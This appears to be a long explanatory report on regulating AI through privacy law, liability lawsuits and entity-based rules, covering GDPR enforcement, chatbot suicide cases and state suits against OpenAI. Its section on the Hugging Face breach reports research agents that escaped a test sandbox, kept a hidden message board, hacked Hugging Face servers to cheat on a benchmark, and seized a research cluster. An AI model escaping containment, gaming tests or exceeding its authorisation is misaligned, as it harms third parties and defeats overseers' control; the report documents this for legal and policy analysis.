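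If a model is not anonymous, the people whose data it contains may have a right to erasure. In an ordinary database, a company can find a person's record and delete it, but a model has no such record. During training, each passage of text slightly changes a huge number of weights, and each weight reflects a huge number of passages, so nobody can simply pick out the weights that hold one person's address.

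The surest method is to remove the data from the training set and retrain the model from scratch. In the earlier example of 10,000 chips running for 100 days, retraining would take another 100 days and cost about $25 million at the rental prices Heim and Koessler used, so no developer will do it for each request.

Some methods cost less than retraining a model without the personal information, but they are less reliable. A developer can train the model further so that it stops repeating the information, a method called unlearning. This can damage related knowledge, and researchers have sometimes recovered information that unlearning was supposed to remove. A developer can also filter the model's output, but the information stays in the weights, and a filter on a name may block answers about everyone else who shares it. Neither method changes copies of an open model that people have already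 downloaded.

People are therefore better protected if they can opt out before training. The EDPB suggests letting them do so without giving a reason. It also suggests letting people report a model that recites their data, so that the developer can reproduce the problem and try to make the model unlearn the data.

If a developer trained a model unlawfully, regulators can choose a proportionate remedy, which in a serious case could include erasing the model. A company that uses someone else's model should check whether the developer built it lawfully. But if the developer later makes the model truly anonymous, the EDPB considers that the GDPR no longer applies to running it, and that the earlier violation should not affect its use. This gives developers a good reason to stop their models leaking personal data, but it also means a company may be able to keep benefiting from data it had no right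 to use.

### Contesting an automated decision

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that a system makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing someone a loan. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

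Article 22 covers only decisions made by automated processing alone, which leaves a gap. The Dutch tax agency, for example, could have argued that its officials made the decisions, not its model. The Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. It ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it, so a scoring company can no longer escape Article 22 just by pointing out that the lender made the final decision.

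The right to contest an automated decision helps people who know about the decision and have the energy to fight it. Winning may get one applicant's loan reconsidered while the system keeps scoring everyone else the same way.

The European Commission proposed changing Article 22 in its recent reforms. The member states' first draft, which emerged in March, appeared to drop the change, and EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed this.

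### The EU's proposed AI clause

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to state that companies may rely on legitimate interests to train AI, which may settle the argument over that ground in developers' favour. The proposal is part of the Digital Omnibus, the package that also delayed the AI Act's high-risk rules.

Member states initially opposed the clause. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported in April 2026 that their latest draft explicitly rejected it. The EU's data protection authorities, by contrast, had supported the clause in February provided it came with safeguards, according to Agence Europe.

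On October 21 the member states, acting through the Council, agreed a position that includes a clause on AI, Article 88bis. According to *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), from the German AI site KIberblick, the clause would let companies use personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of a legitimate interest. The Council of the EU presents the wider package as simplification in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, describes it as protecting trade secrets while weakening data protection. The Council did keep the GDPR's existing definition of personal data, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

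None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to adopt its own position in February 2027, and the two must then negotiate.

How much the clause would change depends on whether companies would still have to weigh their interests against other people's. KIberblick points out that developers already often rely on legitimate interests, and sees the clause as settling a disputed practice. The privacy group noyb thinks it would do much more. Its *AI: EU Member States approve "digital expropriation"* (2026) argues that the law would automatically assume that the company's interest prevails, even for old chats and for people who have never used the company's products. The Council added references to the right to object and to companies' general duty to comply, but noyb says both would apply anyway.

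If noyb is right, the debt-advice chatbot would pass the third step without anyone considering what the people on the forum expected. If the clause only confirms which ground a company may use, the company would gain some certainty but still have to do the weighing.

### Italy's ban and its annulled fine

On March 20, 2023, a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI withdrew the service there. On April 11 the Garante agreed to suspend the ban in return for a list of changes, and OpenAI restored the service before the end of the month.

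OpenAI made its privacy policy easier to find and gave people in the EU a form to opt out of having their data used for training, according to IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) adds that OpenAI introduced an age check. A single national regulator, Italy's Garante, had changed a leading AI product within weeks, without having to prove injury.

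The fine came much later, in November 2024, when the Garante ordered OpenAI to pay €15 million and run a six-month public information campaign. It had found, among other things, that OpenAI had begun training without first identifying a legal ground for it. On March 18, 2026, the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026), Rome's court of first instance, annulled the whole decision.

The court did so because the Garante no longer had authority over the case. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with a base in the EU deals mainly with the regulator of the country where it has that base. OpenAI had no EU base when it launched ChatGPT, so every national regulator could act. It set up an Irish subsidiary four days after the fault, and Ireland's regulator recognised it as OpenAI's EU base in February 2024. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations completed before then. The court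 ruled that a pending case must move to the new lead regulator unless the original regulator has already made a final decision.

PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15m fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) stresses that the court never considered whether OpenAI had broken the rules on training. The court examined only one of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal. Other European regulators had already sent their files to Ireland. Canadian regulators did rule on the substance in May 2026, and found that ChatGPT had collected personal data without valid consent from the start.

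Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, still acts against AI companies where it can. In July 2026 it fined the operator of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, €158,000, a small sum for an AI company. Radiocor's *AI: sanzione Garante Privacy per Character.AI* (2026) reports that the fine was for failings that included the service's safeguards for children.

The Garante's ban on DeepSeek has lasted longer. It blocked the Chinese company's chatbot in January 2025, after DeepSeek answered its questions by denying that EU law applied. The ban was still in place in March 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum. But DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so an Italian company can run the models on its own computers without sending any data to China. That largely solves the privacy problem but doesn't address concerns about what the models can do.

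### Ireland's negotiated commitments

Most large American AI companies have their EU base in Ireland, so the Irish regulator, the Data Protection Commission (DPC), matters more than any other. It tends to negotiate with companies before penalizing them.

In June 2024 Meta agreed to pause its plan to train on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. It resumed almost a year later with clearer notices, an easier way to object and technical measures to hide identities. In August 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission went to the High Court to stop X from using public posts to train Grok, and X agreed the next month to stop permanently. The Cross-Border Data Forum considers both outcomes successes, but points out that negotiated changes set no precedent and leave other companies with little guidance on what the law requires.

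The latest case concerns AI agents, which can carry out tasks in a user's email and messaging accounts. Several companies planned to train their models on private messages their agents had accessed. The Data Protection Commission announced in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (December 4, 2026) that these companies had dropped the plans. It had told them that such training "is not compliant with the GDPR". Several also promised not to train on special category data, though talks on that continue.

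The DPC was particularly concerned about the people who write to an AI agent's user. If someone connects an agent to their inbox, it can read a friend's message about a miscarriage, even though the friend hasn't agreed to this and probably doesn't know the agent exists.

These commitments may protect more people than any fine has, and the DPC obtained them before the training. But the statement does not name the companies, so users cannot tell which ones made commitments. It also covers only training, so an agent may still read the friend's message to help its user.

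Critics doubt that the DPC will act if companies break their commitments. According to PPC Land, noyb calculated in 2025 that Ireland had collected only 0.6 percent of the fines it had imposed on large companies, with billions of euros still under appeal. Across Europe, 1.3 percent of GDPR cases between 2018 and 2023 led to a fine. These figures are a fair measure of punishment, but they leave out cases like Meta's, where the company changed its plans without being fined.

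### Deleting models in the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) instead uses its power to stop unfair or deceptive business practices, together with a law on children's data. Its strongest remedy is to make a company delete a model as well as the data used to train it.

In 2021 the FTC required Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, to delete facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos. The company had misled users about its use of facial recognition and kept their photos after they closed their accounts. In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, had to destroy algorithms built on data its app had collected from children without their parents' permission. In 2023 the FTC reached a similar settlement with Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain whose facial recognition system had wrongly marked customers as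 likely shoplifters. Rite Aid also accepted a five-year ban on using the technology for surveillance.

Deleting an entire model trained on unlawfully obtained data removes the benefit of breaking the law, which a fine may not do. It also avoids having to find one person's data in the weights.

But none of these companies had built a large general-purpose model. Deleting one would destroy tens of millions of dollars' worth of computing and shut off a service that many businesses depend on, so a regulator would need a very serious violation to justify it. A deletion order also would not remove copies that others had already downloaded.

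A California bill introduced with SB 27 in December 2026 would ban sales of sensitive personal data for AI training, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. Attorney General Bonta supports it. The ban could stop data brokers from selling people's medical or location records to AI developers. But if it covers only sales, it would not stop companies that already hold such records from training on them, which would favour companies with many users.

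### Dangerous models trained on lawful data

A privacy regulator's powers depend more on where a model's training data came from than on what the model can do. A model trained on virus genomes and laboratory protocols might help someone make a pathogen, but its training set could contain no personal data. The GDPR would then place almost no limits on building it. President Biden's executive order addressed this kind of system with a compute threshold for biological models.

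The EDPB tells regulators applying the legitimate-interests test to consider whether a developer has tried to prevent deepfakes, phishing and other misuse, but this is one factor in deciding whether the use of personal data is fair. A developer that avoids personal data, or has a sound legal ground for using it, does not have to show that its model is safe.

Privacy law could also hinder a compute cap, because privacy regulators would have good reason to keep customers' records from the cap's auditors.

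### Surveillance and the power of large firms

Defenders of privacy law reply that AI poses dangers besides catastrophe. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, argue that the United States never properly regulated the markets that AI depends on, including data brokers, search engines and cloud computing. They say this led to widespread corporate surveillance and a few very powerful companies. They accept that rules for the leading AI developers may be necessary, but think those rules would not address these problems. They want a new federal agency to protect data and competition as well as require safety testing.

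The risk of surveillance is a strong reason to limit AI through privacy law, and a compute threshold does not address it. A company allowed to train on private messages has a reason to collect and keep more of them, and the European Data Protection Board warns that indiscriminate scraping may lead people to censor themselves.

The effect on large firms is harder to judge. noyb argues that weaker rules would mainly help companies such as Google and Meta, because they have been collecting personal data for decades and most European companies lack the data and money to compete. But according to PPC Land, Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, has claimed that the GDPR makes data about 20 percent more expensive for European firms than for American ones.

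Both could be right, because privacy rules vary in how they affect large firms. A duty to inform people is easier for Meta to meet than for a start-up that scrapes the same kind of posts. Meta can notify its users inside its own apps and give them a form to object, while the start-up has no easy way to reach the people who wrote the posts. A ban on training on private messages has the opposite effect, since it most restricts the companies that hold the most messages.

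## Lawsuits and liability after harm

Lawsuits begin only after someone has been harmed, but the prospect of paying compensation can make companies careful beforehand, without a regulator having to predict which systems will be dangerous. The developer usually knows its system best, and if it has to pay for harm, it has a reason to look for the cheapest way to prevent it.

Suppose a chatbot tells someone to take a dangerous dose of a medicine, and the person ends up in hospital. To win compensation from the developer, the patient generally has to prove four things:

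- duty: the developer owed its users some level of care
- fault or defect: the developer was careless, or the chatbot was defective
- causation: the patient would not have taken that dose without the chatbot's advice
- loss: the patient suffered something a court can put a price on, such as hospital bills, lost wages or pain

### Negligence, strict liability and product liability

The second requirement, fault or defect, depends on which kind of claim the patient brings.

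| Type of claim | What the patient has to show about the developer | Main difficulty with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | It did not take reasonable care | Nobody has settled what reasonable care is |
| Product liability | It sold a defective product | A chatbot may count as a service, and "defective" is hard to define |
| Strict liability for dangerous activities | It carried on an abnormally dangerous activity | Courts reserve this for a short list, such as blasting |

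Courts in negligence cases sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. If a $1 million filter would cut the chance of a $500 million loss from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, it would prevent $2.5 million of expected harm, and a careful company would install it. In an AI case, the patient's lawyers would have to establish those probabilities from the developer's test results. The developer could also point out that its competitors had no such filter, which often helps a defendant but is not decisive.

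Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. Courts don't have to decide what was reasonable, and the company has a reason to look for precautions that no court would have thought to require. But companies also pay for accidents they could not have prevented, which may discourage useful work.

Product liability in the United States is only partly strict. When the complaint concerns a product's design, many courts ask whether a safer design was feasible, which is close to asking whether the company was careless.

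### The EU's revised directive

The EU has rewritten its product liability law, which dates from 1985. The new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, and treats software, including AI, as a product. Victims can claim for injury, including medically recognized psychological harm, and for damage to personal property or data, without having to prove carelessness. Companies also remain responsible for defects they introduce later through updates.

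The directive also makes it easier for victims to prove their case. If a victim has a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and it must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim may only have to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely.

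These presumptions make liability partly dependent on regulation. A breach of the AI Act's high-risk safety rules would help a victim's case, but most of those rules do not apply until December 2027 or later. Until then, someone injured by a high-risk system can cite fewer breaches.

The directive has other limits. Only people, not companies, can claim under it. Discrimination and loss of privacy do not count as damage in themselves, so the directive would have been little use to the Dutch parents who lost their childcare benefits. A developer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may remove that defence. A companion law would have made it easier to prove fault in AI cases, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025.

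### Chatbots and suicide

The leading American cases concern teenagers who died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in federal court in Florida over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. According to Fortune (2026), he had sexualized conversations with a chatbot based on a Game of Thrones character. The claims by Garcia and other families against Character.AI and Google included negligence, product liability, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices.

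In May 2025 the judge let most of Garcia's case proceed. She treated the app as a product for the claims about its design, and declined to rule at that stage that a chatbot's output is speech protected by the US Constitution. Both points matter to later cases because a developer that wins on either one may avoid product liability altogether.

No jury tested these claims, because the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (JURIST, 2026) reports that the court dismissed the case but gave the parties 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the case. According to ABC 17 News, the agreement covered Google and Character.AI's two founders, and the defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The court filings contained no admission of liability, and the terms were not public at the time.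 A secret settlement compensates the family, but other developers cannot learn from it how much a similar death would cost them, as they could learn the cost of pirating books from Anthropic's public $1.5 billion settlement.

In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. They allege that ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with their son and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death, and has argued that he broke its terms of use. The case has not reached a verdict, and many similar suits have followed. By December 2026, Judge Ethan Schulman of the same court was handling 33 coordinated cases against OpenAI, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

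One of the newest lawsuits comes from the father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026. The suit alleges that ChatGPT romanticized death, and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services when the boy expressed suicidal thoughts. Tech Justice Law (2026), the advocacy group that brought the case, accuses OpenAI of negligence.

A central question in the coordinated cases is whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI says it is a service, which would take it outside product liability law. The families reply that they are challenging its design, and say OpenAI chose to make the chatbot emotionally engaging at the expense of safety. The EU's directive has largely settled this question for Europe, while American courts are deciding it case by case.

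These families have better evidence than most victims of AI, because a chat log records exactly what the system told the user. A rejected job applicant, for example, has no comparable record. But a log cannot show what the teenager would have done without the chatbot, and a defendant can point to illness, trouble at school or other influences. Jurors will have very little science to help them decide whether the chatbot caused the harm.

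Lawsuits seem to have changed what the companies do before any court has ordered them to. In September 2025, after a suit over a teenager's suicide, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said he was "encouraged" by the steps OpenAI had taken, according to Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). OpenAI introduced parental controls that month, and Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for under-18s in November, while Garcia's case was pending. But legislators, regulators and journalists were pressing both companies at the same time, so it is hard to say how much of the change the lawsuits caused.

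### States as plaintiffs

State attorneys general can also sue, usually without having to prove that the company caused a particular death. In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, accusing it of marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). The state also wants to hold Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally liable. Personal liability could add a good deal of deterrence, because a fine on a company falls mainly on its shareholders.

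Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the suits as coordinated, with the same lawyers and long identical passages, although each state filed in its own courts. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety. They also say that it collected children's data without proper consent. OpenAI responded that it built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving it.

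Nine state courts may now each reach a different answer on much the same facts. That could be expensive for OpenAI and confusing for others, but unlike a mistake in a federal statute, one court's mistake would not bind the whole country.

Iowa's complaint includes a separate count on how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. This count arises from the breach at Hugging Face that summer, not from anything ChatGPT told anyone.

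### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is the fullest public account of the breach, so much of the record comes from the company the states are suing. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, published a separate report on the models' behaviour the same day.

OpenAI was training and testing research models, including one that it never meant to release. Some of the tests measured how well the models could hack, so OpenAI ran the models with weaker safeguards than its public models have, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. In May 2026, AI agents running on these models began to leave notes for one another on a shared server that they used to install software. By the end of the month, some had found a way through the server to the internet.

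An internal team noticed some of this in late May. In early July the agents' activity crashed the server, and OpenAI's security staff closed one weakness and rebuilt the server. But the people leading that response did not know about the notes or understand what they meant. OpenAI restarted the hacking tests, and by July 8 the agents had restored their message board and internet access.

The agents were trying to cheat on the test. It had 898 problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the problems that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Some agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers. They broke into dozens of its servers, using previously unknown flaws and login details accidentally left exposed online, and took a limited amount of private data. At least one agent wrote in its reasoning that this was "arguably unauthorized".

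Most of the agents already had the answers they needed. But they had read about the test online and wrongly believed that OpenAI would also check how they had reached the answers, so they kept going, which did not improve their scores. From July 13 they turned back to OpenAI's own network and eventually gained full control of a research cluster.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and disclosed it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI says its own monitoring raised an alert on July 19, eleven days after the agents had got back onto the internet, and that its staff connected it to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement on July 21, calling the breach "an unprecedented cyber incident". A week later, it disclosed that the agents had also used four accounts on other companies' services. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by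 one of its models* (2026) reports that, the day before the July 21 announcement, OpenAI had described a separate incident in which it paused an unreleased model that had escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.

OpenAI later described the breach as a "warning shot". It quarantined the model most responsible, delayed some training, and promised better isolated test environments and more computing power for monitoring models' reasoning. Hugging Face's chief executive praised OpenAI's cooperation.

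### California's suit

Despite Hugging Face's goodwill, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes hundreds of agents attacking Hugging Face for about two and a half days. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous.

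Bonta also alleges that this was part of a pattern. He says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered his subpoenas with little more than blog posts, public information and redacted messages. OpenAI replies that Bonta is singling it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. It says it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

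The complaint alleges that OpenAI learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, but in its August account OpenAI credited its own alert with the discovery. The warning signs in May probably matter more than this dispute, because OpenAI had already seen agents reach the internet once and will find it hard to argue that it could not have foreseen it happening again.

California's two legal claims, unfair competition and public nuisance, are both old. The state's unfair competition law forbids unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices, which Bonta says include OpenAI's assurances about safe testing. A public nuisance endangers or obstructs the whole community, as a polluted river does. California's courts have extended the idea before. In 2017 an appeals court upheld a nuisance ruling against companies that had promoted lead paint. Applying it to software tests would still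 be a considerable step, since most of the danger Bonta describes has not yet caused any damage.

The state wants OpenAI to pay penalties, change its practices, and give up any profits it made from the risky ones. The unfair competition law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on what counts as a violation. If the court counted eighty escapes, the maximum would be $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If it counted a million misled customers, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. The order to change its practices may be the most valuable remedy, because it could require better containment before a worse accident. Such an order would resemble regulation, except that a judge would write the rule and it would bind only OpenAI.

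The new EU directive would not have helped here, because Hugging Face is a company rather than a person and OpenAI had not put its research model on the market.

OpenAI's published timeline also gives the state useful evidence, including that staff saw warning signs in May. Another company might therefore decide to investigate less thoroughly or publish less. Laws that require incident reports, like those in California and New York, reduce this problem by giving companies less choice about what to disclose.

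### The case for existing law

California's ability to sue supports the view that AI needs few new laws. Steven Sinofsky, who once ran Microsoft's Windows division, made a version of this argument in a September 2026 essay. In *AI regulation*, Neely (2026), an adviser on AI governance, summarizes the essay as a parable drawn from the history of encryption, in which governments tried for years to control a core technology and then abused the controls. Neely adds that rules written before people agree on how a technology fails tend to lock in the wrong fix and are hard to remove. He thinks negligence, computer misuse and disclosure law already cover the harms seen so far.

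Some conservatives also want to rely on existing tort law, which covers compensation for injuries (Bolt, 2026, *Here's What a Conservative Approach to AI Regulation Could Look Like*). Its appeal is that it needs no new agency, licence or compute threshold. Courts decide cases on the facts of an actual accident, and a start-up that harms nobody pays nothing.

The Hugging Face breach is a good test of this view, but fits it only partly. Negligence law could cover a company that ignored warning signs. Computer misuse law is less suitable, because the main federal hacking statute punishes intentional intrusion, and OpenAI says no human directed the agents. Existing law may well turn out to cover such a breach, but a company planning a test next month can't be sure how.

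Bonta supports both approaches. White reports that he insists existing laws apply to AI and is enforcing them, but also supports a new bill on developers' liability and the proposed cap on research compute.

### When a company cannot pay

Even clear and perfectly enforced liability law would not fully deter a company that could cause more damage than it can pay for. Its expected liability is

probability of harm × the smaller of the loss and the company's assets

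If a company worth $20 billion has a model with a 1 percent chance of causing other people $200 billion in losses, the expected harm is $2 billion. But the company can lose no more than it has, so its expected liability is 1 percent of $20 billion, or $0.2 billion, which is a tenth of the expected harm.

This affects which precautions are worth buying for the company. Suppose it could halve the danger by spending $0.5 billion. That would prevent $1 billion of expected harm, so society should want the company to do it. But it would save the company only $0.1 billion in expected liability, so a company that cared only about money would refuse.

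A start-up, or a small firm that modifies an open model, could be in this position, but the largest developers are not, at least on paper. Anthropic's valuation of roughly $1.75 trillion is almost nine times the loss in the example. But market value isn't the same as available cash, and the shares would fall just as the victims began to sue.

### When a company can pay

A rich company may still expect to pay far less than the cost of the harm it causes. Suppose the developer in the example can afford the full $200 billion, but victims have only a 30 percent chance of proving their case. They might fail because logs are missing, because several models were involved, or because a criminal used the model and the court blames only the criminal. The developer's expected liability then falls from $2 billion to $0.6 billion.

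Delay reduces expected liability further. If victims win after five years and the company values money at 10 percent a year, a payment then is worth 1/1.1^5, or about 62 percent, of the same payment now. That lowers expected liability to about $0.37 billion, less than a fifth of the expected harm. The copyright case against Ross Intelligence took more than five years to get through its first appeal, so five years is not a pessimistic assumption. The executives who took the risk may have left before the company has to pay.

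Some losses are too large for any company to pay. If courts valued each life at $10 million, a pandemic that killed a million people would cause a loss of $10 trillion, more than five times Anthropic's market value and more than any insurer could cover. American nuclear plants, which face a smaller version of this problem, carry $500 million of private insurance each and contribute to a shared pool of roughly $16 billion. Federal law caps their liability at that total and leaves Congress to decide what to do about losses beyond it.

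### Weil's proposals

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University in New York, has proposed ways to make liability work even for catastrophes. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that courts or legislatures should treat developing the most dangerous systems as an abnormally dangerous activity, so that victims would not have to prove carelessness. He also makes a more unusual proposal about punitive damages, which a court adds on top of compensation.

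Weil reasons that nobody can collect damages after a sufficiently large catastrophe, so courts should charge for the risk earlier, when a related but smaller accident happens. For example, suppose a company's conduct creates a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, which is an expected harm of $100 million. It also creates a 1 in 20 chance of a smaller accident that does $20 million of damage. To make the company bear the catastrophic risk as well, a court would have to add $2 billion in punitive damages (20 × $100 million) whenever the smaller accident occurred.

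A company that expected this would have a strong reason to prevent near misses and to find out how much worse they could have been. The Hugging Face breach, which did limited damage but revealed a much larger danger, is the kind of event Weil means.

Current law is an obstacle to Weil's proposal to base punitive damages on the size of the risk. American courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness. In 2003 the US Supreme Court also indicated that they should rarely exceed nine times the compensation, and in the example they would be 100 times the compensation. At nine times, the court could add only $180 million, or 9 percent of what the calculation requires.

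A jury would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that did not happen, and expert estimates can easily differ by a factor of 100. The right award would be $20 million if the true chance was 1 in 10 million, but $2 billion if it was 1 in 100,000. Courts are good at establishing what happened, but here they would have to make the kind of forecast that liability was supposed to make unnecessary.

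Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more cover for systems that could do more harm. This helps with limited assets, because the $20 billion company could not operate unless an insurer covered the damages it could not pay itself. With its own money at risk, the insurer would want to inspect the company's safety work before setting a price, and so would do part of a regulator's job. A careless developer would pay more or be refused cover.

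Insurers usually set prices from long records of similar accidents, such as house fires. For a swarm of agents escaping from a laboratory, they have one well-documented case and a handful of minor ones. They might charge so much that only the largest developers could afford cover, or they might refuse to sell it, in which case a legal requirement to buy insurance would amount to a ban. If they competed for business by charging too little, developers would be insured but have little reason to be careful. Insurers can also fail, so mandatory insurance increases the amount victims can recover but still leaves a limit.

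### Harm that money cannot repair

Compensation cannot bring back a child who has died, but liability still has a purpose in such cases because the threat of having to pay may prevent later deaths. However, a developer that releases a model capable of helping to start a pandemic may get no chance to learn from the first judgment against it, and a severe enough catastrophe may also stop the courts from working.

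The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1984 that liability works better than regulation when companies know more about a risk than the government does, and that regulation works better when companies could not pay for the harm or might escape a lawsuit. AI developers know more than the government, as OpenAI's slow and partial answers to California's subpoenas illustrate. When a chatbot gives bad medical advice, the other two conditions also mostly favour liability, because a large developer can pay and the patient has the transcript as evidence. For an engineered pandemic, those two conditions favour rules that apply before the model exists.

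## Rules aimed at companies, and laws that combine approaches

A rule that applies before a model exists cannot depend on what the model turns out to do, so compute thresholds use the planned size of the training run. In a 2025 paper, Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, argue that frontier AI law should instead apply to large developers as organisations, an approach they call entity-based regulation.

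### Regulating the developer

Their sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. It counts only work on models meant to handle a wide range of intellectual tasks, so a company that spent heavily on software for reading X-rays would be exempt. The $1 billion figure is illustrative, and lawmakers could instead count only spending on compute.

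Like "compute regulation", "entity-based regulation" can mean very different burdens. The paper describes a range of possible duties without choosing among them. The lightest rules would require a developer to disclose its riskiest activities and any dangerous abilities it found. A stricter law could require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or outside auditors for high-stakes decisions. The strictest could require operating licences and continuous inspection, as at nuclear power plants.

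Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. Regulators approve individual drugs because a drug does not normally become riskier after it leaves the factory, but they supervise banks because something a bank does can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight. AI developers also keep changing their products, and a fault in one model can spread if the company uses it to build or monitor others.

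They expect a spending trigger to survive changes in training methods that would make compute harder to count. When governments first adopted compute thresholds, nearly all of a model's training compute went into pre-training. By 2025, industry observers estimated that later stages used 10 to 20 percent. Harder cases may follow. If a model keeps learning while customers use it, lawmakers would have to decide whether all of that use counts as training. If a large model discovers a more efficient design and the developer uses it to train a small successor, they would have to decide whether the law covers the successor. With a spending trigger, lawmakers can tell whether the company is covered without answering either question.

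They also wouldn't have to define a "new" model. A covered company could report on all its models at regular intervals, and also whenever it made a decision likely to add major capabilities or serious risk.

Some dangers don't come from any single model. A spy might steal a training method, or an employee might sabotage a safety system. A company might run dozens of small models together, each below the threshold. It might also combine a highly capable agent that lacks secret information about biological weapons with a weaker model that has it.

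The Hugging Face breach supports this part of the argument because it was a failure in how OpenAI ran its tests, and one of the models involved was never meant for release. A rule on testing procedures could have covered the breach, but a rule triggered by a model's release would not have.

Laws in California and New York already combine the approaches by using training compute to identify developers and also regulating how large developers govern the internal use of their models. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this kind of hybrid a sensible intermediate step.

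They are more critical of use-based rules. Their example is HB 1709, a Texas bill from 2025 that would have required impact assessments for AI systems with a "material impact" on access to jobs and services. They argue that an employer might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, since an algorithm decides who sees the post. This is a good argument against a loose definition of "decision", but it is much weaker against a law like California's SB 947, which applies when an employer disciplines or dismisses someone.

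### Small companies with dangerous models

A developer could try to avoid a spending trigger by dividing its research among several subsidiaries. Courts and regulators have long dealt with this in banking, labour and bankruptcy law, where they can treat companies under common control as one. An attempt would also be easy to notice because there are so few frontier developers.

A company that really is small is harder to deal with. At the rental prices Heim and Koessler used, $1 billion would pay for about 14 training runs of 10^26 operations. Salaries and failed experiments would use up much of that budget, but a company could still train a model above California's compute threshold and stay well below the spending trigger. A start-up that distilled someone else's model would spend far less.

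Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that entity-based rules may be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and admit that they "do not have any very good answer". Strict limits on who may possess or use such models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. Ball and Ramakrishnan would invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, partly with the help of frontier models. They think entity-based rules would still be necessary in that world, because the largest developers would be the first to encounter new risks.

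### Spending, revenue, users and test results

Lawmakers can also choose which companies to regulate by revenue or number of users, or which models by test results. Four hypothetical companies show how much the choice matters.

| Company | Research spending above $1 billion | Revenue above $500 million | More than 1 million monthly users | Dangerous ability in tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer with a popular chatbot | Yes | Yes | Yes | Possibly |
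| New laboratory with $3 billion to spend and nothing on sale | Yes | No | No | Possibly |
| Start-up that trains an open model on virus data and gives it away | No | No | Unknown | Yes, if anyone tests it |
| Companion app built on another company's model | No | No | Yes | Probably not |

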